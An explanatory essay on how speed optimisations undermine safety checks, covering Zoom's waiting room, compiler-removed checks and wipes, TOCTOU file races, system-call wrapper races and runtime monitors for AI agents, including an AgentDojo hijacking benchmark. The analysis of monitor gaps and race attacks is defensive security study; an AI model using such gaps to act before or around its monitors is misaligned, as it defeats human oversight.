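# How performance optimisations weaken safety checks in deployed systems

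## What a safety check promises and what it assumes

A safety check is a step in a computer system that decides whether to allow an action. An operating system runs one when a program asks to open a file, and a bank runs one before a cash machine pays out. A performance optimisation is a change that makes a system faster or cheaper to run without changing what it is meant to do. Most optimisations don't affect safety checks, but some remove something a check relies on, such as the time to finish before the action starts. The check still runs, gives correct answers and is logged, but the harm it should have stopped can happen anyway.

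The video-meeting service Zoom had a fault of this kind in the spring of 2020. The host of a meeting could switch on a waiting room, where newcomers saw a blank screen until the host let them in. The host's decision was the check, and it did keep people without approval from entering the meeting. But Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in *Zoom's Waiting Room Vulnerability* (2020) that Zoom's servers were already sending everyone in the waiting room the meeting's live video and the key to decrypt it. The app did not display the video, but a visitor with moderate technical skill could have recovered it. Citizen Lab did not identify any meeting where this had happened.

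Zoom reported a fix on 7 April. The next day its chief executive appeared to say that the servers had never sent audio or video to people waiting to be admitted, but Citizen Lab had received video, though no audio, in its own tests. Citizen Lab could only guess that the servers sent the video to make admission to the meeting feel instantaneous.

### The order of events

In a safe design, a guarded request passes through five events in this order: the request arrives, the check starts, the check returns a verdict of allow or refuse, the system takes the action, and the action has an effect. An effect is a change or disclosure outside the part of the system where someone can still undo it. In Zoom's waiting room, the request arrived and the check started, but the server sent the video and it reached the visitor's device before the host gave a verdict.

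Action and effect need separate places on this timeline because a system can do a lot of work that it can still undo. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted database actions this way. Ordinary changes to stored records are "protected", meaning that the system can and must undo them if the transaction fails. Other actions, such as operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings, are "real", and nobody can undo them. After a mistaken payment, the bank can run a compensating transaction, a second entry that tries to correct the error. A disclosure is harder to correct because a second message can't make the recipient forget the first.

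The commit point is the moment after which nobody can undo an operation's effects, and designers of reliable storage plan operations around it. In LibreTexts' *All-Or-Nothing Atomicity I*, the system checks permissions before the commit point and waits until after it to do anything externally visible, such as printing a cheque or firing a missile. An action can therefore begin before a safety check returns its result without doing harm, as long as the commit point comes after that result.

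An exposure window is the time, or the amount of output, during which an effect can occur without a valid verdict. For a visitor in Zoom's waiting room, the window began when the server started sending video and ended when the host admitted or removed the visitor. If the host took ten minutes to look at the list of names, the server sent the visitor ten minutes of video.

### Four conditions

Coverage means that every action that needs a check gets one. For example, if a museum searches bags at its main entrance but not at its café's street door, visitors can carry unsearched bags through the café into the galleries. Selective checking is the optimisation that threatens coverage. It saves time by checking only a sample of requests, or only those that look risky, or by exempting a route that the system's designers trust.

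Coverage is also easy to overstate. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that screens the actions of AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as files, shells and network connections. An earlier version claimed that there were 123 paths from agent to system and that all of them were checked. A later count found 59 paths, with checks on 43, and the paper withdrew the claim. Unfinished work explains at least six of the gaps, so this is not an example of optimisation weakening a check, but it does show that a claim of 100% coverage means little until someone has listed all the paths.

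A safety check assumes identity, meaning that the thing checked is the thing used. If a surveyor inspects a used car and the dealer then delivers another of the same model and colour, the surveyor's report is accurate but describes the wrong car. A program can avoid this problem by making a private copy of the data, then checking and using that copy. Copying takes time and memory, so programs optimised for speed often skip it and check the data in place, where another program can still change it before it is used.

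Currency means that the verdict is still true when the system acts on it. Suppose an employee leaves a firm on Friday, and on Monday the old badge still opens the door. The firm was right to issue the badge, but the facts have changed since. Caching, or storing an answer for reuse, threatens currency. Butler Lampson's *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) lists what a designer can do when a stored answer depends on facts that change: tolerate stale answers, treat the stored answer as a guess and confirm it before use, or update or discard it whenever the facts change. Tolerating stale answers may be fine for a web page, but for a permission it means giving up currency.

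Saltzer (1996) drew much the same distinction in a teaching note, *Hints versus caches*. A hint is allowed to be wrong because there is a quick way to test it, whereas a cache has to be authoritative, which makes it harder to build. If a system stores verdicts and never confirms them, it is using a cache, and its designers have taken on the harder task of making those verdicts authoritative, whether or not they realised it.

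The condition that Zoom broke was precedence: the verdict has to arrive before the effect. A shop lets a customer leave with a coat while the card terminal is still connecting. By the time the bank refuses the payment, the coat is two streets away. (One could also call Zoom's fault a failure of coverage, on the grounds that the host's approval governed the display and nothing governed the stream. The remedy is the same on either reading, namely to hold back the video and the key until the host approves.)

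Two optimisations, speculation and asynchrony, can break precedence. Speculation means starting work before knowing whether it is wanted or allowed. The processor flaw Spectre arises from speculation, and some AI guardrails speculate by screening an answer while the model is still producing it. Asynchrony means starting a step and moving on without waiting for it to finish.

Silvanovich (2021), a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team, studied seven calling apps and found a fault in Google's Duo. Duo showed the caller's video to the recipient before they answered, so the two phones had to connect early. The receiving phone was meant to switch off its own outgoing video before the connection came up, but Duo issued that instruction asynchronously, so the connection could come up first. A few frames from the recipient's camera might then reach the caller before anyone had answered.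 The fix, in December 2020, was to remove the asynchronous call from the code. It had never made Duo faster, because nothing in the step it deferred could have caused a delay.

An even smaller mistake can disable a check entirely. StudioCMS, a program for managing websites, had an asynchronous function that decided whether a user could manage stored files. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32101* (2026), the surrounding code called this function without waiting for its answer. The code received a placeholder instead, which the programming language, JavaScript, treats as "true". Every request therefore passed the check, so any logged-in user with the lowest role could upload, rename or delete files.

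### The reference monitor

The classic account of what a check needs comes from military computing. Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, but worried that a user might write programs to defeat the machine's controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for a panel of experts, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The report required that the mechanism be protected from tampering, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

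The second requirement is coverage. Anderson argued that if a system suspends checking for some programs, those programs become part of the monitor and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to test. His example was a Honeywell machine of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system would therefore count as part of the monitor, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to test completely.

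Anderson's list leaves out identity, currency and precedence, but his monitor met all three conditions because of its position. It stood directly between the program and the data, so each access attempt waited for its own verdict, and the verdict applied only to that attempt. The three conditions become separate problems once a designer moves the check to improve performance, for instance into a cache of earlier verdicts or onto another processor that works in parallel.

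In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the design principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They wrote that proposals to gain performance by remembering the result of an authority check should be "examined skeptically", because the system must systematically update the remembered results whenever someone's authority changes. They offered this, like all their principles, as a warning rather than an absolute rule. They also acknowledged that keeping access up to date can involve hard choices. If an owner withdraws access while another user has the file open, letting that user finish may expose something sensitive, but cutting them off at once may ruin their work.

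Designers of AI agents have recently taken up both ideas. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that mediation is complete only if the agent cannot bypass it, which in practice means isolating the agent. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts an agent's system calls, which are requests to the core of the operating system, and evaluates each one before it runs. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) suspends each tool call, works out the state that the call would produce, and then either discards that state or runs the call and commits it. Both systems follow the safe order in the timeline because they decide on each call before it takes effect.

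Not everyone uses "mediation" so strictly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls mediation "non-blocking in the common case" because evaluation is fast enough not to hold the agent up. This could mean that the agent waits briefly for the verdict or that it doesn't wait at all. Only the first design is a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, because an agent that doesn't wait may act before the check finishes.

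### Wrong verdicts and missing checks

A check can meet all four conditions and still give the wrong answer. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents and distinguishes confinement from authorisation. Confinement guarantees that every effect passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside ever observes a refused effect. Authorisation is the decision about which effects to release, and the paper reports measurements of it but no guarantee. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent, the system cut the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. Given the confinement guarantees, the attacks that still succeeded did so through effects that the monitor had examined and released. These were errors of judgement that no optimisation caused and that an earlier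 verdict would not fix.

Openly removing a check is also not a failure of optimisation. If an operator switches off a filter to save money and announces it, others can see and dispute the choice. A check that nobody wrote doesn't belong with the failures of optimisation either. The messaging app Signal once let a caller connect a call without the other person's consent because its code did not verify which side a certain message had come from. Silvanovich judged the design largely sound and attributed the fault to that missing check.

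### Why checks attract optimisation

Latency is the time that one request takes, including any wait for a busy resource. Throughput is the rate at which a system completes requests. A check on the path of every request adds to the latency of each one, and it can also limit throughput if it uses a shared machine. The added latency grows with load. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* gives a formula for this. If tasks arrive at random and a resource is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, a task that needs the resource for one second takes 1/(1 − *u*) seconds. A check that takes 20 milliseconds on an idle machine will take 40 when the machine is half busy and 200 when it is 90% busy.

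Faster hardware for the rest of the system does not help much if the safety check still takes as long. If a check takes a tenth of each request's time and nothing else can run until it finishes, unlimited computing power for the other nine tenths makes the system at most ten times faster. As engineers speed up everything else, the check takes up a larger share of the time that remains.

Suppose a full check takes 100 milliseconds, looking up a stored verdict takes 1, and 99% of requests find a stored verdict. The average time falls to 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2 milliseconds, a fiftyfold gain, whether or not the stored verdicts are still correct. Batching, or handling many requests together so that they share a fixed overhead, raises throughput but makes the earliest requests in each batch wait for the rest. If the requests are safety checks, the designer must decide what the guarded actions do in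 the meantime. If they go ahead, they run before their checks have finished.

Most verdicts are "allow". Hempel and colleagues note that when violations are rare, validating work at the end adds less overhead than blocking it at the start. Interception itself can be fast. Their monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time the AI model needs. A human reviewer's verdict takes far longer, so the temptation to start work before the verdict arrives is strongest in that case.

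Lampson advises designers to continue without waiting for the response when a step has a highly variable delay, such as reading something over a network, provided they have a way to postpone the response's effect on the rest of the system. The equivalent for a safety check is to start the work but hold its effects until the check returns a result. Zoom's servers started the work early without holding back its effects.

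## How an optimisation can keep the results and lose the guarantee

Before engineers swap a slow version of a program for a fast one, they need some reason to think that both do the same job. For a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, the reason may even be a mathematical proof. Guarantees get lost anyway, and the argument for why has three premises:

1. Engineers accept an optimisation if it preserves a stated notion of equivalence between the old version and the new one.
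2. That notion usually covers final results.
3. Some guarantees depend on order, timing or intermediate states.

Engineers can follow their own rules and still accept an optimisation that removes a guarantee. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) gives a small example. A program holds a variable at zero and puts a secret in it only if a test of the user's privileges succeeds. A compiler that assumes the test will usually succeed may store the secret before the test and restore the zero if the test fails. The variable ends up with the correct value either way. But an unprivileged run briefly has the secret in memory, where a bug elsewhere could expose it even though the test failed.

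### What a compiler has to preserve

The C language standard lets a compiler change a program in any way, as long as the result behaves as if the computer had followed the source code line by line. Programmers call this the as-if rule. Behaviour here covers what the program writes to files and screens, and how it uses variables labelled "volatile", which something outside the program may read or change. It usually excludes running time, power consumption and memory use.

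Cryptographic programmers often make both branches of a decision do the same amount of work, so that an observer with a precise clock can't tell which branch ran. If one branch repeats a calculation, a compiler may do it only once. Both branches still compute the right answer, but one is now faster, so the observer can tell which one ran.

The first premise fits compilers well. D'Silva and colleagues define a correct optimisation as one after which an observer can't tell the old program from the new, and they note that the literature usually doesn't state what the observer can see. Outside compilers, equivalence is often defined more crudely. A team that speeds up a web service may confirm only that its tests still pass, so equivalence means whatever the tests measure. A cruder definition leaves more properties unchecked, and the safety guarantee can be one of them.

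### The wipe that nothing reads

A program that handles a password or a cryptographic key should overwrite it after use, so that a later bug can't expose it. The program never reads that memory again, so overwriting it doesn't affect the program's results. Compilers delete writes that nothing reads, an optimisation called dead store elimination, so they delete this one too and leave the secret in memory. Michael Howard of Microsoft described the problem on a public mailing list in 2002.

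Losing a memory wipe can matter as much as losing a check, although a wipe doesn't pass or fail anything. In January 2016 the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, fixed a flaw that let a malicious server read a user's private keys. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) attributes the flaw to a bug that disclosed memory, combined with faulty wipes. The paper also examines eleven open-source security projects. Four used wiping methods that could fail, and another four had a wiping function but did not use it consistently.

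Researchers had proved dead store elimination correct several times. D'Silva and colleagues reworked the reasoning to find out how a valid proof could allow the wipe to be removed. In their version, a security analyst picks a state that the optimised program can reach, and the compiler writer has to find a state of the original program that looks the same to an observer. If the observer sees only the values that go into and come out of functions, the compiler writer can always find a match. If the observer also sees what a finished function leaves behind in memory, the analyst can pick a state that has no match. The two cases use the same proof method and differ only in their model of the machine.

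### The test that came too late

In 2009 the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, lost a check in the same way. A driver for virtual network connections used a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address, before testing whether the pointer was null (pointed to nothing).

GCC, the compiler, deleted the driver's check for a null pointer. Red Hat (2009) quoted the reasoning from GCC's manual, which is that using a null pointer would have halted the program, so a pointer the program has already used can't be null. The manual also warns that in some environments a program can use a null pointer without halting, and the kernel was one of them. MITRE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, records that local users could gain privileges through the driver if the kernel was built with this optimisation left on. The compiled kernel no longer contained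 the check, although reviewers could still see it in the source code.

The kernel's developers responded by turning off the optimisation for the whole kernel. In the notes to that change, Teo (2009) said of a similar mistake in another driver that the real fix was to test the pointer before using it, and that the new setting only made the mistake harder to exploit. Such mistakes turned out to be common. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that looks for code a compiler may discard for similar reasons. The tool found 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed.

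This case doesn't quite fit the second premise, because the final results did change. A user could gain privileges that the source code seemed to deny. The compiler still followed the standard, which places no requirements on a program once it uses a null pointer. The wipe is a similar case. Sourceware's *Erasing Sensitive Data*, a chapter of the GNU C library manual, explains that compilers remove wipes because no correct program could read the memory afterwards, but objects that a wipe is a precaution against bugs. A more accurate second premise would be that equivalence usually covers the final results of correct programs. This limit is a problem for safety checks, because many of them exist in case the program is incorrect.

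### Two threads and two flags

Processors also change the order of steps. Suppose two threads, A and B, run at the same time on separate processor cores and share a bank balance that only one thread may update at a time. Programmers call the code that updates the balance a critical section. Each thread has a flag in shared memory, and both flags start at 0. To enter the critical section, a thread sets its own flag to 1 and then reads the other thread's flag. It enters only if it reads 0.

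As long as memory handles these four steps one at a time, with each thread's write before its read, the two threads can't both enter. If A reads 0, its read came before B's write. A has already written its own flag by then, and B hasn't yet read it, so B will read 1. Of the six possible orders of the four steps, one lets in only A, one lets in only B, and four keep both out, so a practical lock also needs a way to break ties.

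Writing to shared memory is slow, however. To avoid waiting, a core puts each write in a store buffer, a small private queue, and carries on with the next instruction. Now the following can happen:

1. A sets its flag to 1, and the write waits in A's store buffer.
2. B sets its flag to 1, and the write waits in B's store buffer.
3. A reads B's flag from shared memory and gets 0.
4. B reads A's flag from shared memory and gets 0.
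5. Both threads enter the critical section.
6. The two writes reach shared memory.

A core looks in its own buffer before it reads shared memory, so each thread sees its own writes in the right order. A thread running alone would compute the same results with or without the buffer. But the lock depends on the order of events across two threads, which the buffer can change. The lock no longer meets one of the four conditions, currency, because each thread acts on "the other flag is 0" after the other thread has set that flag.

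The remedy is a memory fence, an instruction that delays a thread's later reads until its earlier writes have reached shared memory. Each thread needs one between its write and its read. If only A has a fence, B can still read A's flag while it is 0 and keep its own write in the buffer until A has read B's flag. The programmer must also stop the compiler from swapping the write and the read. A fence brings back the wait that the store buffer avoids, so programmers use fences only where the order matters.

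D'Silva and colleagues want compiler optimisations re-examined and adapted for security, as they once were for new processors. Most of these optimisations date from a time when their designers could assume that memory handled all steps in a single order. When processors stopped working that way, researchers had to re-examine the optimisations and develop memory fences to adapt them.

### What a monitor can enforce

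In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a single run of a program, and can stop it before a forbidden step takes effect, can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. One example is "Send nothing over the network after reading this file." The rule "Every request eventually gets an answer" doesn't qualify, because the answer may still come however long the wait has been.

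The rule that two threads must never be in the critical section together is a safety property too. The store buffer broke it by making possible a run that the programmer had ruled out. An optimisation that only removes possible runs can't break a safety property, because every remaining run was already acceptable.

Confidentiality is different because it can't be checked from a single run. If a program prints the number 7, whether it has revealed anything about a password depends on what it would have printed if the password had been different. In *Hyperproperties* (2010), Michael Clarkson and Schneider called this kind of requirement a hyperproperty, meaning a condition on the whole set of a program's possible runs. The standard example is non-interference, which requires that any two runs that differ only in secret data look the same to an attacker. A monitor can still protect a secret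 by enforcing a stricter safety property, like the rule about the file and the network, but it will then also stop some harmless programs.

Removing some of a program's possible runs can break confidentiality. Suppose a specification allows a program to print either 0 or 1, whatever the value of a one-bit secret. That gives four possible runs, and someone who sees the output learns nothing about the secret. A programmer then writes a version that always prints the secret. Both of its runs are among the four, so it meets the specification, but anyone who sees the output now learns the secret. Turning a loose specification into a definite program is called refinement, and it is an ordinary part of engineering.

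*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) describes the hardware version of this problem. A processor's specification usually lets the designer choose exactly when to respond to an interrupt, a signal from a device that needs attention. A chip that responded at once if a secret bit was 1, and later if it was 0, would meet the specification but leak the bit. *Granite* still lets the designer choose the timing, but requires that the choice depend only on public information.

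### Whose fault it is

One may object that the optimiser has done nothing wrong. The programmer wanted the key gone from memory, but the C standard doesn't guarantee that, so the compiler followed an incomplete specification. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe deletions like the one in the Linux driver as neither a compiler bug nor a specification bug, because the specification allows anything to happen. D’Silva and colleagues also say they are not calling compilers buggy for failing criteria that compilers were never designed to meet. In practice, *Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, found that compiler developers expect users to follow the language specification strictly, while users may wrongly assume that their code is secure.

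The objection is correct, and the remedy therefore belongs in the specification, because an optimiser can only preserve a guarantee that someone has written down in a form it can use.

The C standards committee has tried to do this for wipes. The 2011 standard already had a function that must actually write to memory, but it was optional, and Ojeda (2021), in *secure_clear*, found that several major compilers did not provide it. He proposed a new function, `memset_explicit`, which the 2023 standard includes. Its stated purpose is to make sensitive information "inaccessible", and a footnote adds that the write is intended always to happen. This is weak wording for a standard. The C and C++ committees had agreed to express the requirement as a statement of intent, presumably because C's model of a computer doesn't cover memory that a correct program can't read. In *Implement `memset_explicit`*,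 a discussion among LLVM compiler developers, one participant asked whether a version that switched off the machine would comply, since that would also make the data inaccessible.

Sourceware warns that even a guaranteed write may leave copies of a key in the processor's registers, where a library function can't reach them. If the key was only ever in a register, calling the function may copy it into memory, wipe that copy and leave the original in the register.

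The loss of speed depends on how precisely the optimiser can identify what to preserve. D'Silva and colleagues cite a fivefold slowdown for turning off all optimisation and keeping the compiled code consistent with the source. Yang and colleagues modified a compiler so that it exempts only the writes that look like wipes from removal, and measured virtually no slowdown.

### Contracts between hardware and software

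A processor's instruction set is a published specification of what each instruction does to registers and memory. It omits timing so that designers are free to build faster chips. In *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020) proposed contracts that specify what the instruction set leaves out. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) explains that under such a contract, if the software obeys a stated constraint, the hardware must not leak the software's secrets.

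*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes a processor that takes 32 clock cycles to divide one number by another, or only one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1, because it then uses a shortcut. The shortcut never changes an answer, but anyone who can time the division learns whether the divisor was 0 or 1. A leakage contract for this chip could state that division may reveal the divisor. Programmers would then know not to divide by a secret, and the designer could keep the shortcut.

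A contract that listed only the number being divided would be false. Suppose two runs divide the same number, one by 0 and the other by 42. Under that contract they should look identical, but dividing by 0 takes one cycle and dividing by 42 takes 32. A chip satisfies a contract only if an attacker observing the real chip can't distinguish any two runs that reveal the same things under the contract. If the chip passes this test and a program keeps its secrets out of everything the contract lists, the program is safe on that chip, and the programmer doesn't have to study the circuits.

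So far researchers have proved this only for fairly small processors. Reineke lists proofs for three simple open-source designs and for one basic processor that executes instructions out of order. Lau and colleagues have a computer-checked proof for a processor that predicts branches and handles interrupts. They joined it to a proof about a program for the Salsa20 cipher, so a single theorem covers both the software and the circuit. Their processor has a minimal instruction set and runs one thread, and the theorem covers leaks through timing but not power consumption.

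Commercial processors are much harder to verify because manufacturers keep the designs secret and, Reineke reports, current proof methods can't handle their complexity. Researchers instead test these chips by running pairs of inputs that should look identical under a contract and checking for differences. They have found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors this way. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies contract-based testing to open-source designs before manufacture.

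ARM and Intel have also added modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they handle. These modes put promises about timing in the published instruction set, where, according to the objection, they belonged. But they don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation, the source of the Spectre flaw. Reineke also says nobody has yet worked out how to express these promises precisely as contracts. Programmers who use these modes still have no complete list of what the chip may reveal.

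## When the thing checked is not the thing used

In the lock with two flags, each thread acted on a value that the other thread had already changed. A safety check can fail in a similar way, which security researchers call TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use". *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) defines it as a flaw in which a program checks that an object has some characteristic, then takes an action that assumes the object still has it when it doesn't.

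The object may have changed since the check, as when someone edits a contract after the lawyer has read it. Or the name may now refer to a different object, as when the dealer delivers another car of the same model. Bishop and Dilger call this second case a binding flaw, and it breaks the condition of identity. An attacker can exploit it only if the program leaves a gap between check and use and the attacker can change what the name refers to during that gap. If only the administrator can alter a directory, a program that checks and then opens a file there has the gap but is safe from this attack.

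TOCTOU is easy to confuse with a data race, in which two threads use the same memory at once, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing controls the order. (Netzer and Miller (1992), in *What are Race Conditions*, found little agreement about the meaning of the wider term "race condition".) A program can have no data races and still have a TOCTOU flaw. Suppose a bank's program locks an account, reads the balance and releases the lock. It decides the balance is large enough, then locks the account again and pays out. The lock protects every access, but another payment can empty the account between the read and the payout.

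A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw differs from a stale cache because the program runs a fresh check for each action instead of reusing an old result for later requests. The gap between the check and the action may last only microseconds, but it can be much longer when an AI agent waits for a person to approve a command.

### The file behind the name

Some programs on Unix-family operating systems, which include Linux, run with the administrator's powers no matter who starts them. A printing program may need those powers to reach the print queue, but it should print only files that its user is allowed to read. The operating system doesn't enforce this limit, because the administrator may read everything. So in 1979 Unix added a call, `access`, that tests whether the user who started the program could open a given file. The program passes the file's name to `access` and, if the check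 passes, opens the file by the same name.

Each time a program uses a file name, Unix looks it up again, one directory at a time. If the user makes the name point to another file after a correct check, the program opens the new file with the administrator's powers without checking it.

A program can also refer to a file through a handle, which Unix calls a file descriptor. The operating system issues the handle when the program opens the file, and the handle keeps referring to that file whatever later happens to the name. Bishop and Dilger used this difference between names and handles to work out which pairs of calls are risky. Somebody may be able to swap the file between two calls if each looks up the name separately, but not if the first call turns the name into a handle and the second uses that handle.

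They wrote a simple tool to search source code for risky pairs of calls and ran it on version 8.6.10 of the mail program sendmail, which attackers had broken several times before. The tool reported 24 possible gaps. Many were harmless, for instance because the two calls could never run one after the other. Five were real and allowed unauthorised actions on computers set up in certain ways. The most serious could expose other users' confidential files or mail, because sendmail checked one file's permissions and then applied them to another. Version 8.7 fixed that flaw on systems with a call that changes permissions through a handle.

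### Making the race harder to win

Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, began by proving what programmers had long believed, that no sequence of calls is safe if the program can check the user's rights only by name, no single call both checks a file and returns a handle to it, and the attacker can always act in time. The attacker puts a permitted file in place before each check and a forbidden file in place after it. Every check then examines the permitted file and every other call acts on the same forbidden one, so the program has no inconsistency to detect.

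Dean and Hu then relaxed the third assumption. If the attacker wins each race only with some probability *p*, the program can make an attack depend on winning many races. It checks and opens the file, then repeats both calls *k* times, confirming each time that it has opened the same file. With one repetition, the sequence is check, open, check, open. The attacker needs the permitted file in place for both checks and the forbidden file in place for both opens, so must switch files in all three gaps. In general, 2*k* + 2 calls have 2*k* + 1 gaps between them, so an attack succeeds with a probability of about *p* to the power 2*k* + 1.

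To estimate *p*, they attacked the ordinary, unrepeated check. On single-processor machines, they succeeded 14 times in a million attempts under FreeBSD and once in 1.5 million under Linux. On a two-processor machine, where attacker and victim can run at the same moment, they succeeded 117,573 times in a million. They treated a success rate of one in ten as roughly the worst case and recommended seven repetitions, which would require the attacker to win 15 times, with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. A million attempts took tens of hours, so this looked like ample protection.

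A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) replied in a paper also called *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. Their attack defeated the recommended defence in 92, 98 and 100 out of 100 trials on three operating systems. Against 100 repetitions, it succeeded in between 22 and 100 out of 100 trials, depending on the system. Against 1,000 repetitions on Linux, it succeeded in 83.

The formula was correct, but Dean and Hu's value for *p* was wrong. They had relied partly on the file cache, where the operating system keeps recently used disk data in fast memory. They expected the first check to load everything the later calls needed, so that the program would not have to wait for the disk and give the attacker's program time to run. But the cache was designed for speed and did not guarantee that the data would be there. Borisov and colleagues could make the program wait for the disk at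 each call, and could tell when each call had begun. An attacker who wins 99% of races will win 15 in a row 86% of the time. Dean and Hu had also proposed random delays to stop an attacker from synchronising with the program, but the attack succeeded despite them.

Dean and Hu compared their method to cryptography, where a slightly longer key makes the attacker's work vastly greater. But the defender chooses a key at random and keeps it secret, whereas an attacker can influence the odds of a race.

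Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues (2008) proposed a new probabilistic defence in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*. The journal version, *Portably solving file races with hardness amplification* (2008), described it as immune even to an attacker with complete and instantaneous knowledge of what the program was doing. *Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2009) defeated it.

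All these defences shorten the gap between check and use, but none eliminates it. A shorter gap helps against accidents. If files change at random moments, halving the gap roughly halves the number of failures. A shorter gap helps much less against an attacker who can lengthen it again or time the change to fall within it.

A safe way to close the window already existed. The program starts a second process, which gives up the administrator's powers, opens the file with the user's own rights and passes the handle back. The operating system tests those rights as part of opening the file, so no separate check is needed. Dean and Hu knew of this method but thought starting a process was too slow. Borisov and colleagues timed it on Linux at 135 microseconds, compared with 3 for the original unsafe pair of calls. The probabilistic defence took 30 microseconds with seven repetitions and 393 with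 a hundred, so with a hundred it was slower than the safe method and could still be beaten.

### Arguments left in shared memory

A system-call wrapper is software that intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and decides whether to allow them. Security researchers and antivirus makers liked wrappers because they could add a check without rewriting the kernel. In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson observed that wrappers appear to meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor.

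A program passes small arguments, such as a process number, in the call itself, so the wrapper and the kernel read the same copy. Longer arguments, such as a file's path or a network address, stay in the program's memory, and the call contains only a pointer to them. The wrapper follows the pointer and copies the argument to check it. The kernel later follows the same pointer and makes its own copy to use. Between these two steps, another thread of the program can change the argument, so the kernel may use a value the wrapper never checked.

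Watson examined 23 wrappers supplied with the GSWTK toolkit and found that 16 had at least one flaw of this sort. The gap between check and use was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or roughly 2 to 5 microseconds on his machine. Systrace used a separate program to make the decision, which lengthened the gap to more than 100,000 cycles, and to more than 430,000 in one configuration. The length of the gap had no measurable effect on how hard the attack was, and Watson succeeded every time against every package he tried.

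Some of the flaws affected logs instead of permissions. A prerelease version of Sudo, a tool that lets approved users run commands with someone else's rights, used Systrace to record those commands. Watson could change a command after Sudo logged it but before it ran, so the log showed the wrong command. The log would have misled an investigator who relied on it, even though the monitor had run on every call.

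OSnews' *Cambridge Researcher Breaks Open/NetBSD Systrace* reported that the developers of Sysjail, a confinement tool built on Systrace, had withdrawn it and advised against using it at all. The operating system NetBSD switched Systrace off by default in its next release.

### Reading twice to save a copy

The same flaw can occur in a kernel without a wrapper. A kernel copies data from a program's memory into its own before using it, and sometimes it copies the same data twice, which is called a double fetch. Xu, Qian and colleagues explain in *Precise and Scalable Detection of Double-Fetch Bugs in OS Kernels* that kernel developers do this deliberately, for performance. Suppose a message can be as long as 4,096 bytes but is usually 64 bytes or less. Copying the maximum every time would waste memory and processor time, so the kernel first reads a four-byte field that gives the length, sets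 aside the right amount of space, and then reads the whole message.

If the message includes the length field, the kernel now has two copies of the length. It checked the first, but the rest of the code will use the message, which contains the second. Another thread may have changed the field between the two reads. Xu and colleagues describe a Linux flaw from 2016 in which the kernel checked one length and later used the other to decide how much data to send back. A program could use this to read a large piece of the kernel's memory.

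Most double fetches are harmless. A double fetch becomes a bug when the kernel relies on information from the first read that may not hold for the second. In *How Double-Fetch Situations turn into Double-Fetch Vulnerabilities*, Wang, Krinke and colleagues (2017) identified 90 double fetches in Linux, 57 of them in drivers, the parts of the kernel that control devices. They then built a tool to pick out the dangerous ones and ran it on Linux, FreeBSD and Android. It found six previously unknown bugs, three of them exploitable, and the maintainers fixed all six.

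Xu and colleagues searched more broadly and found over 1,000 places where Linux reads a program's memory more than once. Their tool reported 23 new bugs in Linux and one in FreeBSD. Maintainers declined to fix two of the Linux bugs, one because they considered it harmless and the other because it was a false alarm, as code elsewhere could still compare the two reads. Even if every other report was right, only about one in fifty of these repeated reads was a bug. The optimisation is usually safe, but each use needs its own argument for why the second read is safe.

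### Interface design or optimisation

Optimisation did not cause all of these flaws. The file race comes from the design of the Unix interface, which offered a check by name and an open by name but no call that did both with the user's rights. A programmer with no interest in speed would make the same mistake. *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (Wei and Pu, 2005) lists 224 pairs of file calls that could allow such an attack. Performance mattered only later, when the safe remedy seemed too slow.

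The flaw in wrappers is mainly architectural. Their designers wanted to avoid changing the kernel, whose various parts each copy arguments as they need them. One proposed remedy was to copy every argument once into a protected buffer and make both the wrapper and the kernel use that copy. Watson judged that this would significantly reduce performance, so here too performance was a reason against the fix, although it had not caused the flaw.

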